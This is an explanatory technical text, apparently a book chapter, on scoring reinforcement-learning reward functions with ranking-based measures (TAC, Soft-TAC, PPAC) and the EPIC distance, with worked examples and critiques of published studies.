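The person doesn't have to compare every pair of trajectories. They can also compare mixtures, such as a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing. The tester scores each mixture by its expected return. Ranking mixtures shows how much risk the person would accept.

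Suppose a person ranks four outcomes in the order below. The first two reward functions use Knox's returns of 10 for arriving and 0 for staying parked, with a crash at either −50 or −100. The last gives −1 for a crash and 0 for everything else.

| Outcome, best first | Crash at −50 | Crash at −100 | CARLA reward | Only crashes count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 10 | 10 | 1,003 | 0 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
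| 90% arrives, 10% crashes | 4 | −1 | 953 | −0.1 |
| Crashes | −50 | −100 | 501 | −1 |
| Reversed pairs out of 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 (one tie) |
| TAC | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

With a crash reward of −50, the reward function ranks the risky mixture above staying parked, while the person ranks them the other way. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Lowering the crash reward to −100 corrects the order and raises the score to 1.

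The CARLA reward ranks a crash above staying parked but still has a positive score because it orders four easier pairs correctly. TAC gives every pair the same weight, so reversing a crash and a parked car lowers the score no more than reversing two nearly identical drives. With 12 trajectories there are 66 pairs, and reversing one pair lowers a perfect score only to 0.97, so a reward function with a near-perfect score can still contain an error that an agent would exploit. A tester should list the reversed pairs next to the score.

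The last reward function scores 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91, although it gives a car no incentive to leave the garage. A tie lowers the score less than a reversal does, even when the tied pair is the one that matters most for the task.

A score of 1 also shows agreement only on the mixtures that the person ranked. With the crash at −100, the indifference point is 100/110 = 0.909, just above the 0.9 in the example. If the same person would rather stay parked than accept a 1% chance of a crash, this reward ranks the two options the other way, since that mixture returns 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. Testing how a reward ranks rare crashes requires mixtures with small crash probabilities, which people find hardest to judge.

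### When shaping leaves the score alone

Two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping should get the same score. Muslimani and colleagues proved that, in tasks that never end, this holds for every potential if and only if the two options in each pair have the same distribution of start states.

Shaping subtracts the potential of the start state from the return, so it can reverse the ranking of two trajectories that start in different states. Suppose one drive has a return of 5 and another, starting on a different street, has a return of 3. If the potential is 4 at the first start and 1 at the second, the shaped returns are 1 and 2.

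In a task that ends, the final potential must also be zero, as explained earlier. A time limit can break this condition. The food-and-water grid world from Booth and colleagues' study stops after 200 steps, and with γ = 0.99, discounting still leaves 13% of the last state's potential. Muslimani and colleagues fixed the start state when they sampled trajectories from this grid world, but that does not remove the effect of the cut-off.

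They also proved that the score stays the same if a designer multiplies all rewards by a positive number or adds a constant to the reward at every step. The result for adding a constant again applies only to endless tasks, because the added reward can change the ranking of trajectories of different lengths.

### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helps people by giving 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for the food-and-water task and asking them to choose the one that better matched an expert's preferences. Everyone saw the expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips. Each person worked under three conditions: with no further information beyond the reward functions, with their TAC scores, and with the scores and a plot showing where the rankings differed.

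When participants saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with the score and 95% with the plot. Each person made four choices per condition, so about 29 of 44 choices were correct without the score and 41 with it, a relative improvement of 41%. Participants also rated the workload lower with the score, at 1.96 instead of 3.19 on a seven-point scale. They took about half as long, but this difference was not statistically significant and leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

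In this case, the researchers ranked the trajectories by the task's outcome metric, the number of steps without hunger, instead of having an expert rank them. They then used the same metric to decide which choice was correct. The study therefore shows that people can use an accurate score, but not that a human ranking would produce one.

The choices were also fairly easy for anyone who had the score. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward had fewer than two steps without hunger per episode, compared with 30 to 52 for the better reward. Three participants chose correctly every time without help. Real designers more often have to choose between rewards that are closer together, or write one themselves.

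### Tuning eight weights from scratch

In a second study, published in 2026, Muslimani and colleagues had another 11 practitioners set the eight weights of the Lunar Lander reward. One of the researchers, acting as the expert, had watched 148 pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each, without seeing any rewards or metrics. Participants saw 15 of these pairs. After every change of weights, all 11 saw the returns of both trajectories in each pair, and six also saw the TAC score.

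The researchers then trained agents on each person's final weights and counted how often the craft landed on the pad. The average success rate was 0.63 for the people who had seen the score and 0.20 for the five who hadn't (p = 0.042). The test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give a p of about 0.08. The group with the score also reported about 30% less workload. Tuning was still laborious in both groups, and people changed the weights an average of 44 times with the score and 50 times without it.

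The individual results, here in order of TAC, show how much the averages depend on a few people:

| Saw the score? | TAC of final reward | Landings on the pad | Changes of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| No | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| Yes | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| No | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| Yes | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| No | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| No | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| Yes | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| Yes | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
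| Yes | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| Yes | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |

One person accounts for the entire 0.20 in the group without the score. It is also a little surprising that the score made such a difference, because that group could have counted the agreements itself.

Higher scores go with more landings, and the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.5, but in the middle of the table the score is a poor predictor of what an agent will do. The rewards that scored 0.62 and 0.68 are nearly the same. Both give 10 for a safe landing, −10 for a crash and 1 for each leg that touches the ground, and they penalise distance from the pad equally. The one that scored 0.68 also subtracts 0.1 for every step with the main engine on. A hundred such steps cancel the landing bonus, which may be why its agents never landed on the pad.

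The reward that scored 0.73 gives 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else, so an agent that rarely lands safely at the start of training has almost nothing to learn from. TAC isn't meant to detect this problem, since it measures how the reward ranks trajectories, not how easily an agent can find the ones it ranks highly.

The score and the success rate also measure different things. In some of the expert's pairs, both attempts failed, and the expert preferred a craft that crashed quickly to one that wasted fuel by hovering first. A reward can gain or lose points on these pairs without affecting how often the craft lands.

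### Learning the weights from the score

Since manual tuning took so long, Muslimani and colleagues also had a program search for rewards with a high TAC. The usual learning methods improve a reward by making many tiny adjustments, and TAC gives them no direction, because it stays constant until a pair suddenly changes order. *Soft-TAC* replaces the jump with a smooth curve:

Soft-TAC = average of y · tanh(α(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)))

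Here y is 1 if the person prefers τ₁ and −1 if they prefer τ₂, and α sets how steep the curve is. As α grows, each term approaches 1 for a concordant pair and −1 for a discordant one, so the average approaches TAC.

The standard alternative is the cross-entropy loss, which uses the difference in return to estimate how likely the person is to choose each trajectory. The two methods differ most when a label strongly contradicts the current reward. If the reward puts the rejected trajectory 5 points ahead and α = 1, the gradient with respect to the return difference has magnitude 0.99 under cross-entropy and 0.0002 under Soft-TAC. Soft-TAC therefore barely changes the weights in response to such a label, whether the label is mistaken or correct. If the early weights rank a crash far above staying parked, a person's label to the contrary may do little to correct them.

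Muslimani and colleagues proved that random labeling mistakes don't change the best reward under Soft-TAC, as long as the chance of a wrong label is below one half for every pair and some available reward fits all the true preferences. The proof applies as α goes to infinity, but their experiments used α = 1.

Soft-TAC's benefits in practice were uneven. In Lunar Lander, agents landed on the pad 70% of the time with Soft-TAC and 50% with cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). With human ratings of Hopper, the one-legged robot, average returns were 1,011 for Soft-TAC and 991 for cross-entropy. Training directly on the benchmark's own reward gave 2,540.

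Soft-TAC had its clearest success in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where its average best lap took 271 seconds, compared with 278 for cross-entropy and 276 for the default reward. It learned a weight of 7 for progress along the track, while cross-entropy learned 0.5 because a few pairs that the reward could not fit kept the weight low. The preferences in this experiment came from lap times, not people.

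### A ranked chain of policies

TAC can test a reward only on the trajectories a person has compared. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) try to get more out of the same comparisons with the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC). They build a series of policies, each supposedly better than the last, and check whether the reward ranks them in that order.

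The method starts with pairs consisting of a preferred and a rejected trajectory from the same start state. It assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from a single expert whose policy is optimal under the unknown ground-truth reward. From these trajectories, an algorithm estimates Q_E(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and then acting like the expert. A second program learns to imitate the rejected trajectories, which gives the first and worst policy in the chain. Each later policy shifts probability towards the actions with higher expert values:

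π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(Q_E(s, a)/λ)

A larger λ makes the steps smaller. The tester picks some policies from the chain, runs each from the start states, and averages its returns under the reward being tested. PPAC is the Spearman rank correlation between these returns and the order of the chain, averaged over the start states. The tester doesn't have to train an agent on the reward, but does need a simulator or another way to run the policies.

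A step can make the policy worse, although Wang and colleagues state that every step improves it from every state. An action that is good for an expert can be bad for a beginner. For example, a car might drive half the time, otherwise stay parked, and crash on 99% of its drives. If arriving returns 10, parking 0 and crashing −50, the car's expected return is −24.7. The expert always arrives, so Q_E is higher for driving than for parking. With λ = 100, one step raises the share of driving to 52.5% but lowers the crash rate only to 98.2%, so the expected return falls to −25.7. Further steps would eventually make the car safe, but the early part of the chain is in the wrong order.

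PPAC also makes the strong assumption that the expert is optimal. A preferred trajectory is only known to be better than the one it was compared with. In the Lunar Lander comparisons, the expert sometimes preferred a quick crash to a slow one, and PPAC would treat the quick crash as optimal flying. The method suits data in which one trajectory in every pair is a skilled demonstration.

Wang and colleagues tested it on data of this kind from two tasks. In DoorKey, an agent in a grid must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In HalfCheetah, a simulated robot runs forward. The preferred trajectories came from a fully trained agent and the rejected ones from the same agent partway through training.

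| Reward tested | DoorKey: TAC | DoorKey: PPAC | HalfCheetah: TAC | HalfCheetah: PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Ground truth with potential-based shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

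PPAC separates the flawed rewards from the sound ones, while TAC gives a perfect score to every reward except the useless one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the use of pairwise comparisons. But every pair compared a fully trained agent with a half-trained one, so TAC was tested only on easy cases. PPAC also used policies of intermediate quality, 5 in DoorKey and 20 in HalfCheetah. TAC might have revealed the same flaws if a person had ranked trajectories from those policies too.

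Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the chain becomes unreliable when there are too few trajectories to estimate the expert's values, and that a high score is evidence for the reward only in the situations the trajectories cover.

### Scoring rewards that a program has learned

Several papers in 2026 used TAC to evaluate learned rewards, usually with trajectories ranked by a benchmark's own reward instead of by a person. This makes it easy to rank hundreds of trajectories, but the score then measures agreement with the benchmark's reward.

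Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this agreement as their main evidence. Their method, EARS, has a language model propose the features of a reward, then learns the weights from preferences between imagined outcomes, such as a strict lockdown with few infections and a looser one with more. In one version, a language model also supplies the preferences, based on a written description of the goal. For one of two ground-truth rewards in the diabetes simulator, this version scored 0.84, while a language model that wrote the reward directly from the same description scored 0.21. For one ground-truth reward in motorway traffic, writing the reward directly scored 1.00 and EARS scored 0.97.

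Another version of EARS uses preferences generated from the ground-truth reward. Its scores may be somewhat too high because the researchers labeled imagined outcomes with a stand-in for the ground truth, which they had fitted to the ranking of the same 500 trajectories they later used for scoring. They trained no agents on the learned rewards, so the scores don't show how well an agent would treat a patient.

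Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, present a method that learns a reward from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". They evaluated it mainly by training agents and used TAC as a secondary check. They report that, as measured by TAC, its rewards generally agreed better with the benchmark's own reward than those of competing methods did.

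*LEMUR* (2026), which learns rewards for several objectives at once, shows that a reward function can rank whole trajectories well even when its rewards for individual steps look wrong. On Hopper, a competing method, FPbRL, had a higher TAC than LEMUR, although its rewards for individual states matched the ground truth much less closely. This mismatch may be harmless, since potential-based shaping also changes individual rewards without changing the ranking. It may also mean that the reward function correctly ranks only the kinds of trajectory in the test.

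*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) earlier used the score as a filter to discard weak candidate rewards before training. When the researchers checked the filter against 400 preferences, they found that it predicted which trained agents people would prefer only when the set of preferences was large enough. Their main experiments collected 10 preferences per round for at most four rounds, so they concluded that the filter had probably helped little.

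### How many trajectories, which ones, and whose ranking

A rough calculation shows why 10 preferences are too few. Suppose a reward agrees with a person on 80% of all possible pairs, for a true score of 0.6. With 10 independent pairs, the standard error of the measured score is 2 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) = 0.25, so a result of 0.4 or 0.8 would not be surprising. The standard error falls to 0.07 with 148 pairs and 0.04 with 400. Even with all 148 pairs, the Lunar Lander rewards that scored 0.62 and 0.68 are too close to tell apart.

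Ranking a set of trajectories in full produces more pairs for the same effort, though the pairs are no longer independent. Muslimani and colleagues calculated TAC for 54 reward functions in the food-and-water task, first with 1,200 trajectories and then with small subsets. They measured how similarly the two sets of scores ordered the rewards, again with Kendall's tau:

| Trajectories ranked | Average correlation with the scores from 1,200 |
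|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

A correlation of 0.83 means that the small and large sets give the same order for two rewards about nine times in ten. That is good enough to discard a bad candidate but not to choose between two good ones. The task is also tiny, with a 4-by-4 grid and four reward weights, so a dozen trajectories would cover much less of a driving task.

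The subsets worked as well as they did partly because the researchers took equal numbers of trajectories with low, medium and high scores on the outcome metric. A designer who has no such metric can follow their more general advice and collect trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards, or from human demonstrations. The trajectories need to include different kinds of behavior. Fifty drives that all end safely don't show how the reward treats a crash, and agents trained on one reward will rarely find the loopholes in another. For driving, it makes sense to add by hand a crash, a parked car and any loop found by reading the reward terms.

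The person's ranking can also be wrong. Random slips are the less serious problem, because on average they shrink all scores by the same factor and so keep them in the same order. If a person mislabels a share ε of the pairs at random, that factor is 1 − 2ε. With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect reward scores about 0.8 and a reward with a true score of 0.67 scores about 0.53. The tester can estimate ε by showing some pairs twice. Someone who makes independent mistakes 10% of the time will give the same answer to a repeated pair about 82% of the time.

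Misjudgements are harder to detect when the person makes them consistently. If a rater can't see on video how hard a robot presses on a patient's arm, a reward that ignores force may score higher than one that penalises it. Muslimani and colleagues warn that preferences that don't reflect a person's real beliefs could misdirect the whole design process.

People also disagree with one another. Kharyal and colleagues let eight participants rate clips of two simulated robots on scales of their own choosing. The participants used from 4 to 12 levels and often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns under the benchmark's reward. Some of these differences are noise, but others may reflect qualities that the benchmark doesn't measure. Both studies of practitioners avoided the problem by using a single ranking, which was generated from a metric in one study and supplied by a researcher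 in the other. When the result affects several people, a tester can calculate a separate score for each of them, since an average could hide that a reward favors driving that suits passengers but alarms pedestrians.

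## EPIC: measuring the distance between two reward functions

A ranking of trajectories tests a reward function only on behaviour that someone has collected and compared. Gleave and colleagues designed the *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC) for testers who have a second reward function and can compare the two directly, one transition at a time. A transition is a step from a state s to a next state s′ through an action a. The EPIC distance ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones, and computing it requires neither a trained policy nor human judgement.

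### Why subtraction misleads

Averaging the difference between two reward functions over every transition is a simple but unreliable way to compare them. A world with two states, a and b, is enough to show why. At each step the agent can switch states or stay, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The reward R1 gives 1 for moving from a to b. R2 is R1 plus potential-based shaping with Φ(a) = 0 and Φ(b) = 2, so moving from a to b now gives 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 2. R3 gives 1 for staying in b.

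| Transition | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a → b | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| b → a | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| b → b | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The average absolute difference is 1 between R1 and R2, and 0.5 between R1 and R3. By this measure, R3 is closer to R1 than R2 is, even though R1 and R2 have the same best policy, which moves back and forth between the two states, while the best policy under R3 goes to b and stays there. Similarly, multiplying R1 by 10 doesn't change which policies are best, but the average absolute difference between the new reward and R1 is 2.25.

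A useful distance has to ignore both changes. Gleave and colleagues count two rewards as equivalent if, for some positive number λ and some potential Φ,

R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The shaping theorem implies that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies wherever the agent starts and however the environment responds to its actions. EPIC first removes the shaping, then the scale. It is a pseudometric because two different rewards can have a distance of 0, which a metric does not allow.

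### Removing the shaping

To remove shaping, EPIC rewrites each reward in a standard form, a step known as canonicalisation. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when chance picks the action and the next state, and let m̄ be the average of m over all states. The canonical form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

The two middle terms have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with m as the potential Φ. Canonicalisation is therefore a kind of shaping, and it does not change the optimal policies.

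To see why an existing potential cancels, suppose a designer has added γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. This changes m(s) by γΦ̄ − Φ(s), where Φ̄ is the average potential. The term −m(s) then contributes +Φ(s), cancelling the designer's −Φ(s), and γm(s′) contributes −γΦ(s′), cancelling the designer's +γΦ(s′). Only multiples of the constant Φ̄ remain, and −γm̄ removes them.

In the two-state world, with equal weights, leaving a under R1 earns 0.5 on average and leaving b earns 0, so m̄ is 0.25. The canonical reward for a → b is

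1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375

Under R2, leaving a earns 1 on average and leaving b earns −1.5, so m̄ is −0.25, and the same transition gets

2 + 0.5 × (−1.5) − 1 − 0.5 × (−0.25) = 0.375

The other transitions agree too:

| Transition | Canonical R1 | Canonical R2 | Canonical R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → a | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| a → b | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| b → a | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.625 |
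| b → b | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.625 |

Canonicalisation also removes any constant added to every step. This is right in a task that never ends, because with γ = 0.5 an extra 1 per step is the same as giving every state a potential of −2. But it may be badly wrong in a task that can end early. Subtracting 1 from every reward harmed the one-legged robot in *Stable but Wrong*, yet EPIC calculated on the robot's ordinary steps would give a distance of 0 between the original and altered rewards. A tester can avoid this by treating the end of an episode as an extra state, where the agent stays for ever with a reward of 0, and including that state in the comparison. The subtraction then changes every reward except those after the end, so it is no longer a constant.

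### From correlation to distance

Scale is still left to remove. For this EPIC uses the Pearson correlation ρ, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line and doesn't change when either set is multiplied by a positive number. The *Pearson distance* turns it into a number from 0 to 1:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

EPIC is the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards. R1 and R2 have identical canonical forms, so their correlation ρ is 1 and their distance is 0. Without canonicalisation, their correlation would be 0.88 and their distance 0.25. The canonical forms of R1 and R3 have a correlation of −0.12, which gives a distance of 0.75.

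Because of the square root, the distance is not linear in the correlation. A distance of 0.1 means a correlation of 0.98, and a distance of 0.5 means a correlation of 0.5. Two uncorrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, not 1. Rewards with a larger distance than that are negatively correlated, as R1 and R3 are slightly.

The Pearson distance is also half the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards after each is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It therefore obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third.

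### Which transitions count

Computing a correlation requires a set of transitions and a weight for each, which Gleave and colleagues call the *coverage distribution*. The two-state example gave all four transitions equal weight. If the tester had recorded only moves out of a and kept the same canonical forms, the correlation between R1 and R3 would be 1 and their distance 0, because both give a lower value to a → a than to a → b. The two rewards do agree on these transitions, since both lead the agent from a to b, but they differ on what the agent should do from b.

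A tester can't list every transition in most real tasks, so Gleave and colleagues estimate the distance from samples. They draw one batch of 32,768 transitions from the coverage distribution and a second batch of 32,768 states and actions to compute the averages in the canonical form. Each transition in the first batch needs an average over the whole second batch, so the calculation requires about a billion calls to the reward function. This is feasible because calling a reward function usually takes much less computation than running a simulator.

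"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" recommends comparing rewards on a distribution that broadly covers plausible transitions. Rollouts from a random policy often provide enough coverage, while an expert's rollouts may cover little besides the direct route to the goal. Covering every conceivable transition is wasteful because most are impossible, such as a car jumping across town in a tenth of a second.

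The canonical form includes impossible transitions in any case, because it averages over next states whether or not the agent could reach them. This rarely matters for a hand-written formula, but a learned reward may return meaningless values for such transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) set out to correct this weakness. One bad value has little effect if the averages cover many transitions. With 1,000 states and four actions, all equally weighted, an error of 1 on a single transition shifts the canonical correction by at most about 0.00025. But a learned reward may be wrong on many of these transitions if most of them were missing from its training data.

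### What a small distance guarantees

Suppose R_A is the true reward and an agent follows the policy that is optimal for R_B. Gleave and colleagues proved that

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward over the coverage distribution. K measures how well the coverage matches what the two optimal policies do. For every transition, K times its coverage weight must be at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time step. If a policy makes some transition with probability 0.5 and the coverage gives it a weight of 0.001, K has to be at least 500. If the coverage leaves the transition out, no K is large enough and there is no guarantee.

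The proof starts from the fact that R_B's optimal policy does at least as well under R_B as R_A's optimal policy does. The regret is therefore at most the sum of two errors, one for each policy, where the error is the difference between that policy's returns under the two rewards. Over the coverage distribution, the average difference per transition between the standardised rewards is at most 2D. Multiplying by K gives a limit for the transitions the policies actually make, and adding up the discounted steps gives the division by 1 − γ. Undoing the standardisation adds a further factor of up to 4, since canonicalisation can make a reward up to four times as large. The 16 in the bound is the product of the number of errors (2), the 2 in 2D and this factor of 4.

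The printed proof also assumes that the state, action and next state are sampled independently. Uniform weights satisfy this assumption, but policy rollouts generally don't, so the proof supports the theorem better for small worked examples than for most of the experiments.

The limit is very loose. Suppose the agent in the two-state world starts in a and R1 is the true reward. The best policy shuttles between the states and earns 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 1.33. The best policy for R3 goes to b and stays there, which earns 1 under R1, so its regret is 0.33. With uniform coverage, K is 4 and the size of R1 is 0.5, so the theorem limits the regret to 16 × 4 × 0.5 × 0.75 / 0.5 = 48, although no policy in this world can have a regret above 1.33. For the theorem to guarantee a regret of at most 0.33, the distance would have to be at most about 0.005.

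Larger problems make this worse. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for a grid with 100 states and four actions. Gleave and colleagues also prove a version for continuous states, which assumes that rewards change smoothly and replaces K with a measure of how far apart the coverage and the policies' transitions are. Both theorems show that regret goes to zero as the distance does, provided the coverage is adequate, but neither lets a designer realistically forecast regret from a distance of, say, 0.1.

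A large distance does not imply a large regret either. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, and the reward depends only on states, all policies earn the same on average, so optimizing any other reward causes no regret. Later work proved that EPIC has further weaknesses because it ignores how the environment behaves.

### Two simpler measures

Gleave and colleagues had no established distance between reward functions to compare EPIC with, so they built two alternatives. One of them, *episode return correlation*, works on whole trajectories. The tester calculates each trajectory's return under both rewards, then takes the Pearson distance between the two lists of returns. This distance summarizes the scatter plot of the two returns as a single number.

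Like TAC, it can change under shaping when trajectories start in different states, so it is unreliable when start states are random. For example, suppose two drives start on street X and two on street Y, and the final potential is zero. A designer shapes a reward A with a potential of 10 at X and 0 everywhere else, which subtracts 10 from the return of every drive that starts at X. The last column applies the same shaping to the opposite reward, −A.

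| Drive | A | A, shaped | −A, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| From X, poor | 1 | −9 | −11 |
| From X, good | 3 | −7 | −13 |
| From Y, poor | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| From Y, good | 3 | 3 | −3 |

A and its shaped version are equivalent, but their returns have a correlation of only 0.20, which puts them 0.63 apart. The two shaped rewards in the last columns want opposite things, yet they are only 0.20 apart, because the gap between the streets swamps the difference between good and poor driving. A larger potential would bring them closer still. (Gleave and colleagues make this argument in general form, but the potential they print has the same value at both start states. If there were no other start states, that would shift all returns equally and change nothing. The potentials have to differ.)

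The other alternative, *nearest point in equivalence class*, compares rewards by subtraction. It finds the reward equivalent to R_A that is closest to R_B, then divides the difference between them by the difference found when a reward of zero replaces R_A. This deals with shaping and scale in principle, but the result can depend on the order of the two rewards. Suppose there are two equally weighted states, the agent always stays in the state it is in, and γ = 1. R_A pays 0 in one state and 2 in the other, and R_B pays 1 in both. Halving R_A gives 0 and 1, which differs from R_B by 0.5 on average. No rescaling of R_B brings its average difference from R_A below 1. The divisor is 1 in both directions, so the distance is 0.5 from R_A to R_B and 1 from R_B to R_A.

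In anything larger than a toy problem, the search also requires training a neural network by gradient descent to find the best potential, and the training may end without finding it.

### Experiments with hand-written rewards

Gleave and colleagues compared rewards on a three-by-three grid, where EPIC can be calculated exactly. One reward, Dense, is a rescaled and shaped version of another, Sparse. The two look quite different, but the EPIC distance between them is 0. The distance between Path and Cliff, whose best policies differ only if the agent can slip, is 0.27. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.85, so Path and Cliff are similar but not interchangeable.

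PointMass is a slightly larger test in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line and tries to reach the origin. One reward gives 1 when the agent is within 0.05 of the origin, a second adds shaping to the first, and a third is minus the distance from the origin. Each comes with and without a penalty for acceleration. EPIC estimated the distance between equivalent rewards at less than 0.001. For one equivalent pair, episode return correlation gave 0.56 and the nearest-point search gave 0.58, values that would lead a tester to think the two rewards differ seriously.

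The methods also differ in cost. These are the times for 25 comparisons in PointMass on one computer, with the width of the widest 95% confidence interval:

| Method | Time | Widest interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, small samples | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, full samples | 1.9 hours | 0.006 |
| Episode return correlation | 23 minutes | 0.016 |
| Nearest point in equivalence class | 8.3 hours | 0.316 |
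| Training policies on each reward | 4.1 hours | not given |

The quick version of EPIC is precise enough for most decisions, since a tester rarely needs to tell 0.30 from 0.31.

EPIC did not do best in every comparison. With Hopper, the one-legged robot, it put every running reward about 0.71 from every backflipping reward, as if they were unrelated. Episode return correlation gave smaller distances when both rewards favoured the same direction, forward or backward, which seems closer to the truth. Its main weakness, sensitivity to shaping, did not affect this test because all the rewards had similar shaping. Gleave and colleagues accept that episode return correlation may be attractive in such cases, partly because it is easy to program, but warn against using it alone.

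### Learned rewards in an unseen maze

A distance is most useful if it predicts how well an agent will do. Gleave and colleagues tested this in PointMaze, where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards from artificial data based on a ground-truth reward. One method fitted the ground-truth values directly, and another learned from comparisons of short trajectories. The other two were versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations while training a policy to imitate them. These versions differed in whether the reward could depend on the action.

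They measured each reward's distance from the ground truth with three kinds of coverage: rollouts of a random policy, rollouts of an expert, and rollouts of a mixture that occasionally switches between the two policies. Then they trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, where a policy from the original maze would run into it. They measured the new policies' returns with the ground-truth reward, and higher is better.

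| Reward | EPIC: random | EPIC: expert | EPIC: mixture | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| From comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| From demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| From demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

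Policies trained on the two rewards close to the ground truth did well in both mazes, and those trained on the two distant rewards did badly in both. The distances were computed using only the original maze, so they predicted success in a maze the tester had not looked at.

EPIC ranked the learned rewards in the same order under all three kinds of coverage, and each reward's distance varied by less than a factor of two. The alternative measures were far less stable. For example, the nearest-point measure placed the states-only reward learned from demonstrations 96 times as far from the true reward as the one learned from comparisons when coverage was random, but only twice as far when coverage came from an expert.

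The final results cover only four learned rewards in one maze, and the rewards fall into two widely separated groups, so the results mainly show that EPIC can tell good rewards from bad ones. Partly trained versions of the same rewards give stronger evidence, because their distance and regret rose and fell together. EPIC predicts regret less exactly among good rewards. In the new maze, policies trained on the reward learned from comparisons did better than policies trained on the ground truth, by more than the uncertainty in either figure. EPIC doesn't measure how easily an agent can learn from a reward, and adding a potential that pulls the agent away from its goal would still leave the distance at 0.

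Gleave and colleagues also tested deliberately bad coverage. In one test, they confined a random policy to a small square that did not include the goal. The reward fitted to the true values, which had trained near-expert policies, was then at a distance of 0.71 from the ground truth, as far as an unrelated reward. They report that the order of the learned rewards changed in only one of four such tests, but their figures also show the two worst rewards swapping places when the coverage came from a policy that heads for the wrong corner.

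### The Mirage reward

The most instructive failure is the Mirage reward, which Gleave and colleagues built to fail. It is identical to the ground truth almost everywhere in the maze, but near a single "mirage" state it gives a higher reward than the true goal does. This state is far from the agent's start, on the opposite side of the wall, so a random policy rarely reaches it and an expert policy has no reason to go there.

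| Coverage | EPIC distance from Mirage to the ground truth |
|---|---|
| Expert | 0.00005 |
| Random policy | 0.017 |
| Mixture | 0.397 |

Mirage looks better than any learned reward under random or expert coverage, but policies trained on it had ground-truth returns of −30.4 in the original maze and −29.1 in the new one, about as low as those from the worst learned reward. The mixture reveals the error because the expert's moves often take the agent around the wall and the random moves then lead it away from the goal, so some rollouts reach the mirage.

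A rough calculation shows how the distance can be small despite an error this large. Suppose the canonical rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and agree everywhere except near one state, where the faulty reward is 10 higher, and that this bonus is unrelated to the true reward. If one transition in 100,000 happens near that state, the correlation is 0.9995 and the distance is 0.016. If one in 100 does, the same faulty reward function has a correlation of 0.71 and a distance of 0.38.

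The regret theorem doesn't rule this out, because an agent that is optimal for Mirage spends most of its time near a state the coverage almost never includes. In a finite world, this would make K enormous. But a tester who hasn't found the mirage can't know that K is so large, because calculating it requires knowing what the faulty reward's optimal policy does.

The random-policy estimate had a 95% interval of 0.003 to 0.035, much wider than the interval for any learned reward, because the result depended on how often the sampled rollouts strayed near the mirage. An unusually wide interval hints at a problem and is a reason to collect more varied transitions. Under expert coverage, the whole interval lay below 0.0001, so there was no such warning.

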